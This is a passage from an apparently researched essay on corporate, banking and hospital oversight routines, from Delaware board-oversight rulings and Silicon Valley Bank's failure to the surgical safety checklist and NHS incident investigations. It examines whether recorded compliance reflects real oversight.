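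In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Justice Randy Holland set out two ways directors can breach their duty. They may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system", or set one up and then "consciously failed to monitor" it. In both cases, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

AmSouth's board had plenty of evidence that it oversaw compliance. Regulators had ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant, and it hired the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, whose head had presented to the board in each of the past five years. The board's audit committee reviewed the compliance programme every quarter, and the directors received annual training. Holland concluded that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith", and the court upheld the dismissal of their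 suit.

The Treasury's financial-crime unit had taken a much harsher view of the same bank, finding that AmSouth's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight" and that reporting to managers was seriously deficient. The two conclusions are compatible because the agency was judging whether the oversight was good enough, and the court whether the directors had honestly tried. Five annual presentations and a quarterly review were enough to end the lawsuit, even though they had done little to bring the bank's weaknesses to the board's attention.

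### What Blue Bell's minutes left out

For years after the AmSouth ruling, shareholders usually lost these cases. A later case involved Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

A shareholder obtained the board's minutes under a Delaware law that lets investors inspect corporate records, and compared them with what managers had known. Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider near the ingredients. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. In January 2014 an outside laboratory reported two positive results within days of each other, but the minutes of a board meeting the following week do not mention either result.

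The directors did hear some good news. In April 2014 a manager told them about a favourable report from the Texas environmental regulator, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 13 February 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and, according to the minutes, did not discuss the finding. The first recall began four days after the meeting.

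A lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, so the court thought the shareholder was really complaining that these controls had worked badly. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) disagreed because all these controls belonged to management. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to it. The directors replied that managers had regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that managers at any company probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting, so a duty that such briefings could satisfy would be meaningless.

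He wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that the board had to make some effort of its own to monitor it. Shareholders of a company that sells little besides AI models could make the same argument about model safety.

Strine was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so he had to assume that the shareholder's account was true. He also accepted that if the minutes did not mention a topic, that could be evidence that the board had not discussed it. That gives directors a strong reason to put safety on the agenda and record the discussion. But the favourable reports suggest that an agenda item would not have been enough, since managers could have filled it with the same good news. A rule that every positive listeria test goes to the board within two days would have been harder to satisfy with good news alone.

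### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing gave shareholders more than 600,000 pages of records before they sued. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery reasoned that if the board had regularly discussed aircraft safety, so many pages should have contained some trace of it.

According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They said managers raised safety when they chose to, often in connection with production schedules, and the board had no system for receiving employees' safety complaints. Zurn found the claim that the board lacked a reporting system at least as strong as it had been in the Blue Bell case.

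Zurn also let the shareholders argue the second kind of breach, that the directors had ignored a warning. The board held its first call about the first crash more than three weeks afterwards, and attendance was optional. The directors allegedly treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem. David Calhoun, then the lead director, later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly and had considered grounding the aircraft, but the records contradicted this. Zurn took such statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

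The case never reached trial. According to JD Supra, the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with safety experience. The board had already created a safety committee in August 2019.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The following month, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety culture. The committee may have prevented worse problems, but it did not ensure that directors knew what was happening on the factory floor.

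### Whether the courts reward paperwork

Corporate lawyers took these rulings as a reason for boards to keep good records. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) concluded from the Blue Bell opinion that boards should document their deliberations adequately. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggests that, for litigation purposes, the reminder to document oversight may be even more important than the reminder to do it. Delaware strengthened this incentive in 2025, when it limited most shareholder inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders will now find it harder to get emails, which often reveal what directors knew.

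The AmSouth case supports the objection that this rewards paperwork. So does a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies and large businesses. Two of the company's board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one received a briefing on it in February 2019. Neither reported to the full board on the subject in the more than two years before the attack became public. The judge considered this poor oversight of a central risk but not evidence of bad faith, and dismissed the suit.

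Directors are usually also expected to act on the information they receive. The board of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, received detailed reports on the trial of its most important medicine. The reports allegedly showed that managers were counting patient responses that the trial's rules did not allow, which made the drug look more effective. In 2019 a Delaware judge allowed the case against the directors to proceed because, based on those reports, they had apparently seen the problem and done nothing.

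That answer works for boards that receive bad news, but not for a board that sits through regular, reassuring briefings, because that board has a reporting system and has seen no warning. Directors who ask harder questions may even increase their legal risk, because they learn of problems they must then deal with. Courts accept this gap because judges looking back after a disaster tend to find the warnings obvious, and because, as Allen argued, a high bar for liability makes capable people more willing to serve as directors. The Delaware duty can push a board with no system to build one, but it puts much less pressure on a board to improve a weak one.

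### Risk committees by law

Bank regulators went further and specified the routine. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. At least one member needed experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The Federal Reserve's 2014 rules added requirements for companies with at least $50 billion. These companies needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive, and their committees had to meet at least quarterly and keep full records. Congress raised the $10 billion threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

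Research from before the mandate made it look promising. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was highly paid relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and a lower risk of extreme losses on their shares during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

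In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen studied what happened when the law forced banks to adopt a risk committee or a chief risk officer. They compared the change in risk at banks that had to add one with the change at other banks, and also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds. They found no sign that either the committee or the officer reduced risk.

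Both results could be correct. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 50 are cautious and 50 are bold. In a crisis, each cautious bank would lose 2% of its loans and each bold one 6%, whether or not it had a risk committee. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones choose to have a committee, the banks with committees will lose 2.8% on average and the others 5.2%. A researcher might credit the committees for the difference, but a law that forced the remaining 50 banks to set one up would not change any bank's losses. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but a bank's appetite for risk is hard to measure.

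The two studies also measured different things. A high score on the index meant a well-paid, powerful risk officer, whereas a bank could comply with the law by appointing a weak one. The studies also covered different periods. Good risk management should matter most in a crisis, and the years after Dodd-Frank were fairly calm for banks, so a real benefit might not have shown up yet. Other new rules began at the same size thresholds, which makes the effect of a committee hard to isolate. The second study is therefore better evidence about the mandate than about risk management in general, and it gives regulators little reason to expect that requiring a bank to have a committee will make it safer.

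### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported that the bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank had taken large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, which is one of the most basic risks in banking. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money once they doubted the bank.

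The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review listed failures by the bank's directors and managers first among the causes, followed by failures in the Federal Reserve's own supervision. Managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. Their updates did not properly highlight the growing difficulty of covering withdrawals until November 2022, four months before the collapse.

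The reviewers described how one routine stopped working. The bank had set a limit on how much a change in interest rates could reduce its long-term value, and it had broken that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds it held. The bank also adopted gentler assumptions in its internal tests for a run on deposits after it failed them. A director who checked only whether each measure was within its limit would have seen an improvement.

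Examiners had noticed that Silicon Valley Bank's board was too passive. They wrote that directors had not "sufficiently challenged management on the content of the risk information", according to supervisory documents quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*. The board's committees also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and chief auditor, even though those officers' jobs included challenging the chief executive's plans. Bonuses took no meaningful account of failures in risk management.

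For much of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had no working chief risk officer. According to investingLive's *SVB did not have a chief risk officer from April to December* (2023), Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December. Over those eight months the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by four percentage points. Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at Citigroup, told ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that such a gap was not unusual, and that his own post had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. He was also struck by the apparent lack of risk expertise on the board's committee. The vacancy was a bad sign, but it probably did not cause the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds and repeatedly broken its limit while Izurieta was still doing the job.

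Federal Reserve examiners found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which is normally a good sign in an inspection, but too little happened afterwards. They issued 54 formal findings from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. That was about three times as many as at similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, noted that supervisors had identified weaknesses in several examinations but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. They then started work on an informal enforcement action over oversight by the bank's board. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points out that this took more than seven months, and the bank failed before receiving it.

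Supervisors may have mistaken cooperation for progress. In one assessment quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they called managers "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks, but said they were able and willing to address supervisors' concerns. Barr's reviewers concluded that the bank's board had often treated such concerns as a compliance exercise. A bank can close a finding about its risk policy by improving the policy without changing the bonds it holds.

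In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and not to focus too much on processes and documentation. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports that change, since dozens of findings distracted from one simple danger. But some findings about process were right, including that the board was not questioning what managers told it. Examiners failed to force the board to start.

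### Naming the person responsible in Britain

Each member of a committee can easily assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission, set up after the rigging of the Libor interest rate, concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

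The regime requires regulators to approve the people who hold a firm's most senior posts, including the chief risk officer at a large bank. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and a bank must keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. The firm itself certifies every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone.

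If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of the part of the business where it happened for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. This "reasonable steps" duty is stricter than Delaware's, because an honest but careless manager can breach it. The original law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps. Parliament dropped that provision in 2016 before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove they did not.

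A failure at TSB, a retail bank, shows what regulators expect. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. The bank did not return fully to normal until December. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, had obtained written confirmation from the main supplier that it was ready, which might well have been enough for a Delaware court. But in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined him £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready.

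Such cases have been rare, and most of the evidence for the regime's wider effects comes from asking firms. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of those surveyed said that the regime was improving individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. A year earlier, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had learned that many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, although they had trained their staff on those rules. Comparisons like those based on the Sarbanes-Oxley thresholds are difficult because the regime began for all banks on the same day.

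In July 2025 the British government proposed to halve the burden of the regime. It wanted to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute, so that regulators could replace it with something more flexible, and to require advance approval for fewer senior posts. The two regulators proposed smaller changes within their existing powers, to take effect from 2026. For example, firms would have longer to report changes in managers' responsibilities and would do less duplicate certification.

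One of these smaller changes concerns senior managers who leave unexpectedly. A firm could use a stand-in without approval for only 12 weeks, and regulators sometimes took longer than that to approve a successor. Under the proposal, the firm would have 12 weeks to apply for that approval, and the stand-in could stay until the regulator decided. That seems a sensible concession, since someone would remain answerable for the job throughout. The broader plan also keeps the individual duty to take reasonable steps but cuts back annual certification, which produces far more paperwork and fewer visible results.

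## The surgical safety checklist

Researchers can test an oversight routine far more thoroughly in surgery than in banking. Surgeons worldwide perform well over 200 million operations a year, hospitals count the deaths, and thousands of hospitals have introduced the same routine, a list of 19 safety checks that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. Surgical teams are meant to go through the checks aloud at three points in every operation, which gives them a chance to prevent harm rather than review it afterwards. Some hospitals adopted the checklist voluntarily and others because a government required it, and their results have differed widely.

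### Three pauses

| Pause | When | Who speaks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | Identity, consent, site of the operation, allergies, breathing problems, likely blood loss |
| Time out | Before the first cut | The whole team | Names and roles, patient and procedure, antibiotics, scans, expected difficulties |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the theatre | A nurse, then also the surgeon and anaesthetist | Counts of needles and sponges, specimen labels, faulty equipment, plans for recovery |

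At the time out, the surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises any worries about this patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile.

The checklist might work by catching omissions. Antibiotics prevent infection best when the patient receives them within an hour before the first cut, and a busy team can forget them. The checklist might also work by making people speak. A nurse who has already addressed the whole room may find it easier to tell the surgeon that something looks wrong. An inspector can verify that a patient received antibiotics, but cannot tell from a ticked box whether a junior nurse felt free to object.

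### Eight hospitals, before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from large teaching hospitals in Toronto and London to a rural one in Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

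A before-and-after study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from other improvements at the same time. Haynes and colleagues replied that the whole study took less than a year, too short for a general trend to produce such a large fall. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the theatre, but this doesn't fully rule out the effect, since the teams knew about the study either way.

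Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader for the project, support from management, training, and information about its own weak points. The study therefore tested the checklist together with substantial help in using it.

Individual results suggest that catching omissions mattered a lot at some hospitals. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at a hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that share did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the teams were talking to each other more, or perhaps something unrelated to the checklist had changed. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held the briefings and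 introductions, so their data cannot show why complications fell.

Some governments adopted the checklist before it had been tested more rigorously. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programmes when the study appeared, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, a surgeon and the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists. Rapid adoption was understandable because checklists are cheap, but it left later researchers with fewer hospitals without a checklist for comparison.

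### A mandate in Ontario

In July 2010 the health ministry of Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

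The hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations, as Møller, Sørensen and colleagues note in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025). An official who saw only that number would have judged the mandate a success.

Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group either, but they studied nearly every hospital in the province, not just eight that had agreed to take part in an experiment. Their result is therefore a better guide to what happens when a government requires a checklist everywhere. However, nobody observed how the teams used the checklist, so the study is a poor guide to what a checklist can do at its best. The researchers also relied on routine hospital data, which miss many complications.

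### A randomised trial in Norway

Some Norwegian hospitals were not yet using the checklist, which made a randomised trial possible. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which five surgical specialties in two hospitals started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, allows each specialty's results to be compared before and after it adopts the checklist. If care were improving everywhere for some other reason, the specialties still waiting for the checklist would improve too.

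After the hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4%, counting every operation whether or not teams completed it. Where teams completed all three parts, the rate was 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of that decrease came from the smaller hospital, where deaths fell from 1.9% to 0.2%.

This is the best evidence that the checklist itself reduces complications, but five specialties are very few to randomise. Orthopaedic surgery made up 55% of operations with a completed checklist and 33% of those without, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart patients. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the checklist.

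Their figures also imply a complication rate of about 15% for the operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. That is higher than the rate with a full checklist but well below the original 19.9%. Those patients may have been healthier to begin with, or the training may have made teams more careful even when they did not finish the list.

*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, 2019) later used the trial to look for the steps between the checklist and patients' outcomes. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Timely antibiotics for an extra 9% of patients can explain only a small part of that fall. Better communication might explain some of the rest, but a survey run alongside the original trial did not find the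 improvement in safety culture that the researchers had expected. Staff did report that their teams handled complex situations better with the checklist.

### Volunteers in South Carolina and a national programme in Scotland

Haynes later led *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a study of a voluntary programme open to every hospital in South Carolina. Hospitals that completed the programme went through twelve steps, which included adapting the checklist to local needs, testing it on a small scale, and having someone watch and coach the teams, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Fourteen hospitals finished by the end of 2013.

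The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those fourteen hospitals between 2010 and 2013. At the other 44, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, possibly by chance. Together, the two changes amount to a 22% difference in favour of the hospitals that finished.

The two groups had similar death rates and similar trends before the programme, so the comparison is much stronger than a simple before-and-after study. But the hospitals selected themselves, like the banks that chose to have risk committees, and those that completed the twelve steps may have been improving other things at the same time. The comparison group also included hospitals that began the programme and dropped out.

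Scotland introduced the checklist in all its hospitals between 2008 and 2010, so the results there don't come only from hospitals that volunteered. George Ramsay and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, examined 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. The death rate among surgical patients had hardly changed before the checklist, then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and more slowly afterwards. They estimated that the checklist was associated with a total reduction of 37% in the death rate.

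Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the Scottish result. But the checklist was one part of a national patient safety programme that made other changes to surgery in the same years, and this kind of study cannot separate their effects. The result is good evidence for the programme as a whole.

### Recorded and observed completion

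Most hospitals track use of the checklist through a form that surgical teams fill in themselves. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared such forms with what trained observers saw during 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part before the first cut every time, but the observers saw them perform only some of its items. Levy and colleagues attributed the gap to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

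*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, also found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of operations but varied widely in the share of items they completed. Sign out was the least complete part, with less than half of it done. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses observed 193 time-outs at a teaching hospital. Only one of the 11 items, naming the procedure, reached 95% compliance.

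In the most detailed comparison, from Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues checked the electronic records of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021, item by item, against video and sound recordings of the same operations. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the recordings.

| Item | Operations in which the team did it on video (of 45) | Operations in which a nurse ticked it |
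|---|---|---|
| Confirming identity at sign in | 45 | 39 |
| Discussing whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Surgeon's review of critical steps | 31 | 41 |
| Introducing the team | 3 | 43 |
| Any sign out at all | 36 | 42 |

The records therefore include at least six sign-outs that never happened. They also omit some checks that did happen, since teams confirmed every patient's identity at sign in but nurses did not always tick that item. This looks more like careless record-keeping than deliberate deception. Only the circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area, could tick the boxes, and had to do so on a computer for the whole team.

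The 47% probably makes the care look worse than it was. The observers credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Teams counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to be credited as part of the sign out. They also checked the blood oxygen monitor without announcing it. Silent checks may do nearly as well if the checklist works by catching omissions. But if it works by getting people to speak, teams that introduced themselves in only three of 45 operations were missing much of the benefit.

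Ticking an item that nobody mentioned decouples policy from practice. A team can also go through every item without paying attention, which decouples the practice from its purpose. In the Copenhagen recordings, on average, about a quarter of the people in the room were busy with something else, and half of the time-outs took less than 45 seconds. A short time-out may be enough for a simple operation, but no record showed how long a time-out lasted or who listened.

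The study covered a single operating theatre and mostly planned daytime surgery, so the exact gap may differ elsewhere. The staff knew about the cameras and had worked with them for nearly a year. If the cameras affected them at all, they probably used the checklist more carefully than usual. *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance* (Mohammed, Abobakr and colleagues, 2025), an audit at a teaching hospital in Sudan, describes compliance as still inconsistent, especially where resources are limited.

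Observers can also record the finding rate, the share of time-outs that reveal a problem, which the usual forms leave out. *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) reports on 121 time-outs observed in Wichita, Kansas. Although teams covered an average of only seven of the 11 items, about 7% of the time-outs revealed a problem, including one in which the team was about to operate on the wrong part of the body.

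### Why Ontario saw so little improvement

Critics of the Ontario study argued that it had tested a weak version of the checklist programme. According to Møller and colleagues, they objected that most hospitals used the WHO list without adapting it, that staff received written material but no formal training, and that the hospitals reported their own compliance. The critics also thought three months was too short. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leading researcher on patient safety, argued that using the checklist properly requires a team to change how it behaves, which is much harder than ticking boxes.

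Low statistical power (too few patients to detect a real effect) can explain only part of the result. The estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. Ontario almost certainly did not halve its surgical deaths, as the eight hospitals had appeared to do, but it may have achieved a smaller reduction. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, an excellent result for such a simple measure. For complications, the estimate ruled out any fall in the odds much larger than 10%, whereas the Norwegian trial found a fall of about half. Under-reporting in the Ontario data may account for some of that difference.

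The short follow-up is a weaker explanation by itself. Haynes and colleagues started collecting their second set of data in the first week of checklist use, and the whole Norwegian trial took ten months, so prepared teams can apparently improve quickly. Preparing a whole province takes longer, and the improvements in South Carolina and Scotland built up over several years. Three months might therefore have been enough for well-trained teams but not for hospitals that had received only written material.

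Poor implementation is the explanation with the most support. The studies with the clearest improvements all involved training, local leadership or coaching, and the Ontario mandate required little of this. Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues followed 6,714 patients in England for *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, after the checklist had become national policy there. Complications affected 11.2% of patients whose teams completed all three parts, compared with 16.9% of the others, but there was no difference in deaths. Teams may skip parts of the checklist when an operation is urgent or going badly, which would make the checklist look more effective than it is. Mayer and colleagues adjusted for the patients' risks, but it is hard to adjust for problems that arise during an operation.

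The checklist may do less than its supporters think. Anyone can blame poor implementation for a disappointing result, and that explanation is hard to disprove when nobody watched the teams. The favourable studies also combined the checklist with other help, such as training, which may account for some of the benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that results varied considerably. Hospitals that already give antibiotics on time have fewer omissions to catch. On balance, the checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it properly. Its effect on deaths is less certain and, in well-run hospitals, almost certainly smaller than the first study suggested.

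For a regulator, poor implementation is part of a mandate's result. Ontario's ministry could require hospitals to report that they used the checklist, but it could not make surgeons stop and listen. It also could not easily find out when they hadn't, because its information came from the hospitals. Requiring independent observation of even a small sample of operations would have given the ministry much better information, although it would have cost more than collecting forms.

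Hospitals in 70% of the world's countries report using the checklist, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*, so new randomised trials against ordinary care are now difficult. Researchers can still compare ways of introducing and running it. The Texas children's hospital where Levy and colleagues had found the misleading records tried several changes over the next two years. Rogers, Kao and colleagues again used direct observation and found that teams were completing more of the items (*Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, 2014).

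The hospital had held safety workshops, let staff help rewrite the checklist and given teams report cards on their performance. It had also put the circulating nurse in charge of leading the checklist. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, explains that the hospital had originally expected surgeons to lead it but had never defined their role. The hospital chose the nurse partly because the team feared that colleagues would hesitate to raise concerns with a surgeon in charge.

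## Hospital incident reviews and executive visits

Surgical teams use the checklist to prevent harm. Hospitals also have routines for learning from past harm, some of them about a century old. An incident review starts from a known failure, so there is nearly always something to find, but it is much less certain that the hospital will fix it.

### From the event to the proposed fix

The oldest of these routines is the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where doctors discuss patients who died or had complications. Surgeons and anaesthetists began holding them in the early twentieth century. American training programmes for doctors have had to hold them since 1983, and surgical programmes must do so weekly, according to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*.

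*Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events* describes a weekly meeting at three hospitals linked to Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. The meeting includes a summary of every operation from the previous week, and senior trainees present in detail the cases that went wrong. Covering every operation probably makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing case.

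Some hospitals use a more structured meeting, such as the monthly one described in *Models of teaching medical errors*. A senior trainee sets out a timeline of one patient's death, and first-year trainees decide whether an error caused it. Second-year trainees look for the causes behind the error and write an action plan. Third-year trainees judge whether the care met the accepted standard and rate how well the plan would work.

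Doctors may learn a lot from morbidity and mortality conferences, but these meetings seldom seem to change how a hospital works. In a survey of American training programmes in internal medicine, only half had a process for following up the errors they discussed, according to *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum*. Many harmful events are never discussed at a conference at all. However, Pang, Rousseau-Blass and Pang (2018) conclude in *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* that the meetings can measurably improve care. Researchers have struggled to establish whether they do because so many other things affect whether patients recover, as *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* points out.

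After the most serious incidents, hospitals usually carry out a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry that traces the event back to the conditions that made it possible. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, has required these analyses since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*.

*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) summarises how one English mental health organisation investigated suicides among its patients. Staff reported each death through an electronic system, and the head of investigations decided whether it needed a full inquiry. If it did, a senior clinician who had not treated the patient led the inquiry, with written terms of reference and a deadline. The clinician read the patient's notes, asked the family whether they wanted to take part, interviewed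 staff, and wrote a report with recommendations. The clinical director approved the report, and an internal group reviewed it. It then went to the commissioners, the public bodies that paid for the care, which closed the case once satisfied.

In six of the 48 cases, the report identified no root cause. That may have been the right conclusion. According to *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, critics of the method argue that it assumes a single chain of cause and effect, which fits suicide badly.

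### Weak and strong fixes

In one American emergency department, a nurse almost gave a patient the wrong medicine because two similar drugs were next to each other in a dispensing machine. The nurse told the chief nursing officer, and a pharmacist came up straight away and rearranged the drawer, as Tucker and Singer (2013) report in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. Safety researchers consider this a stronger action because it changes the equipment or the process so that the mistake is harder to make. Training nurses to read the label would be a weak action because it depends on every nurse remembering it on a busy night, including nurses who join the hospital later.

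Most incident reviews end with weak actions. *It's time to step it up* reports that Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 root cause analyses and found that most of the solutions involved training, process changes or reminders of existing policy. Hospitals adopted root cause analysis to look beyond individual mistakes, but the solutions most often tried to correct individuals and rarely included a thorough redesign.

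*It's time to step it up* lists several practical reasons. Review teams often lack safety expertise and are often not independent of the people they investigate. They tend to settle on the first cause they find, such as a nurse not following a procedure. They also rely heavily on interviews and meetings, which can miss causes in the physical workplace or the wider organisation. Incentives probably matter too. A manager can hold a training session within weeks and mark the action complete, whereas new equipment needs money and often the agreement of another department.

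Hospital staff often notice little change after reporting an incident. Louch and colleagues cite a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals. Among those who had ever reported an incident, 28% said they had received feedback, 33% thought the main problem had been resolved, and about 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again. These are impressions, and similar incidents can recur even after a good fix. But staff who expect no result have less reason to report the next problem, which leaves hospitals with fewer reports to review.

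### England's deadline for learning

England's National Health Service (NHS) tried to make hospitals learn from serious incidents by specifying when they had to investigate and how quickly. Its Serious Incident Framework, published in 2010 and revised in 2015, required investigations mainly for unexpected or avoidable deaths and injuries, abuse, and anything that threatened an organisation's ability to provide acceptable care.

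The framework applied to NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. A trust had two working days to tell its commissioners about an incident. Within 72 hours it had to review the incident and decide what level of investigation it needed. It then had 60 working days to complete an internal investigation, while an independent one could take six months.

Outsiders could easily check whether a trust had met these deadlines, and they did. Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *Closing investigations*, interviewed 49 people at six trusts who had helped to manage serious incidents. One interviewee described constant attention to how many cases were open, closed or overdue, and said the priority was for each action to be "green", meaning complete. Another recalled that late investigations came up when the Care Quality Commission, the national regulator, inspected and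 rated a trust.

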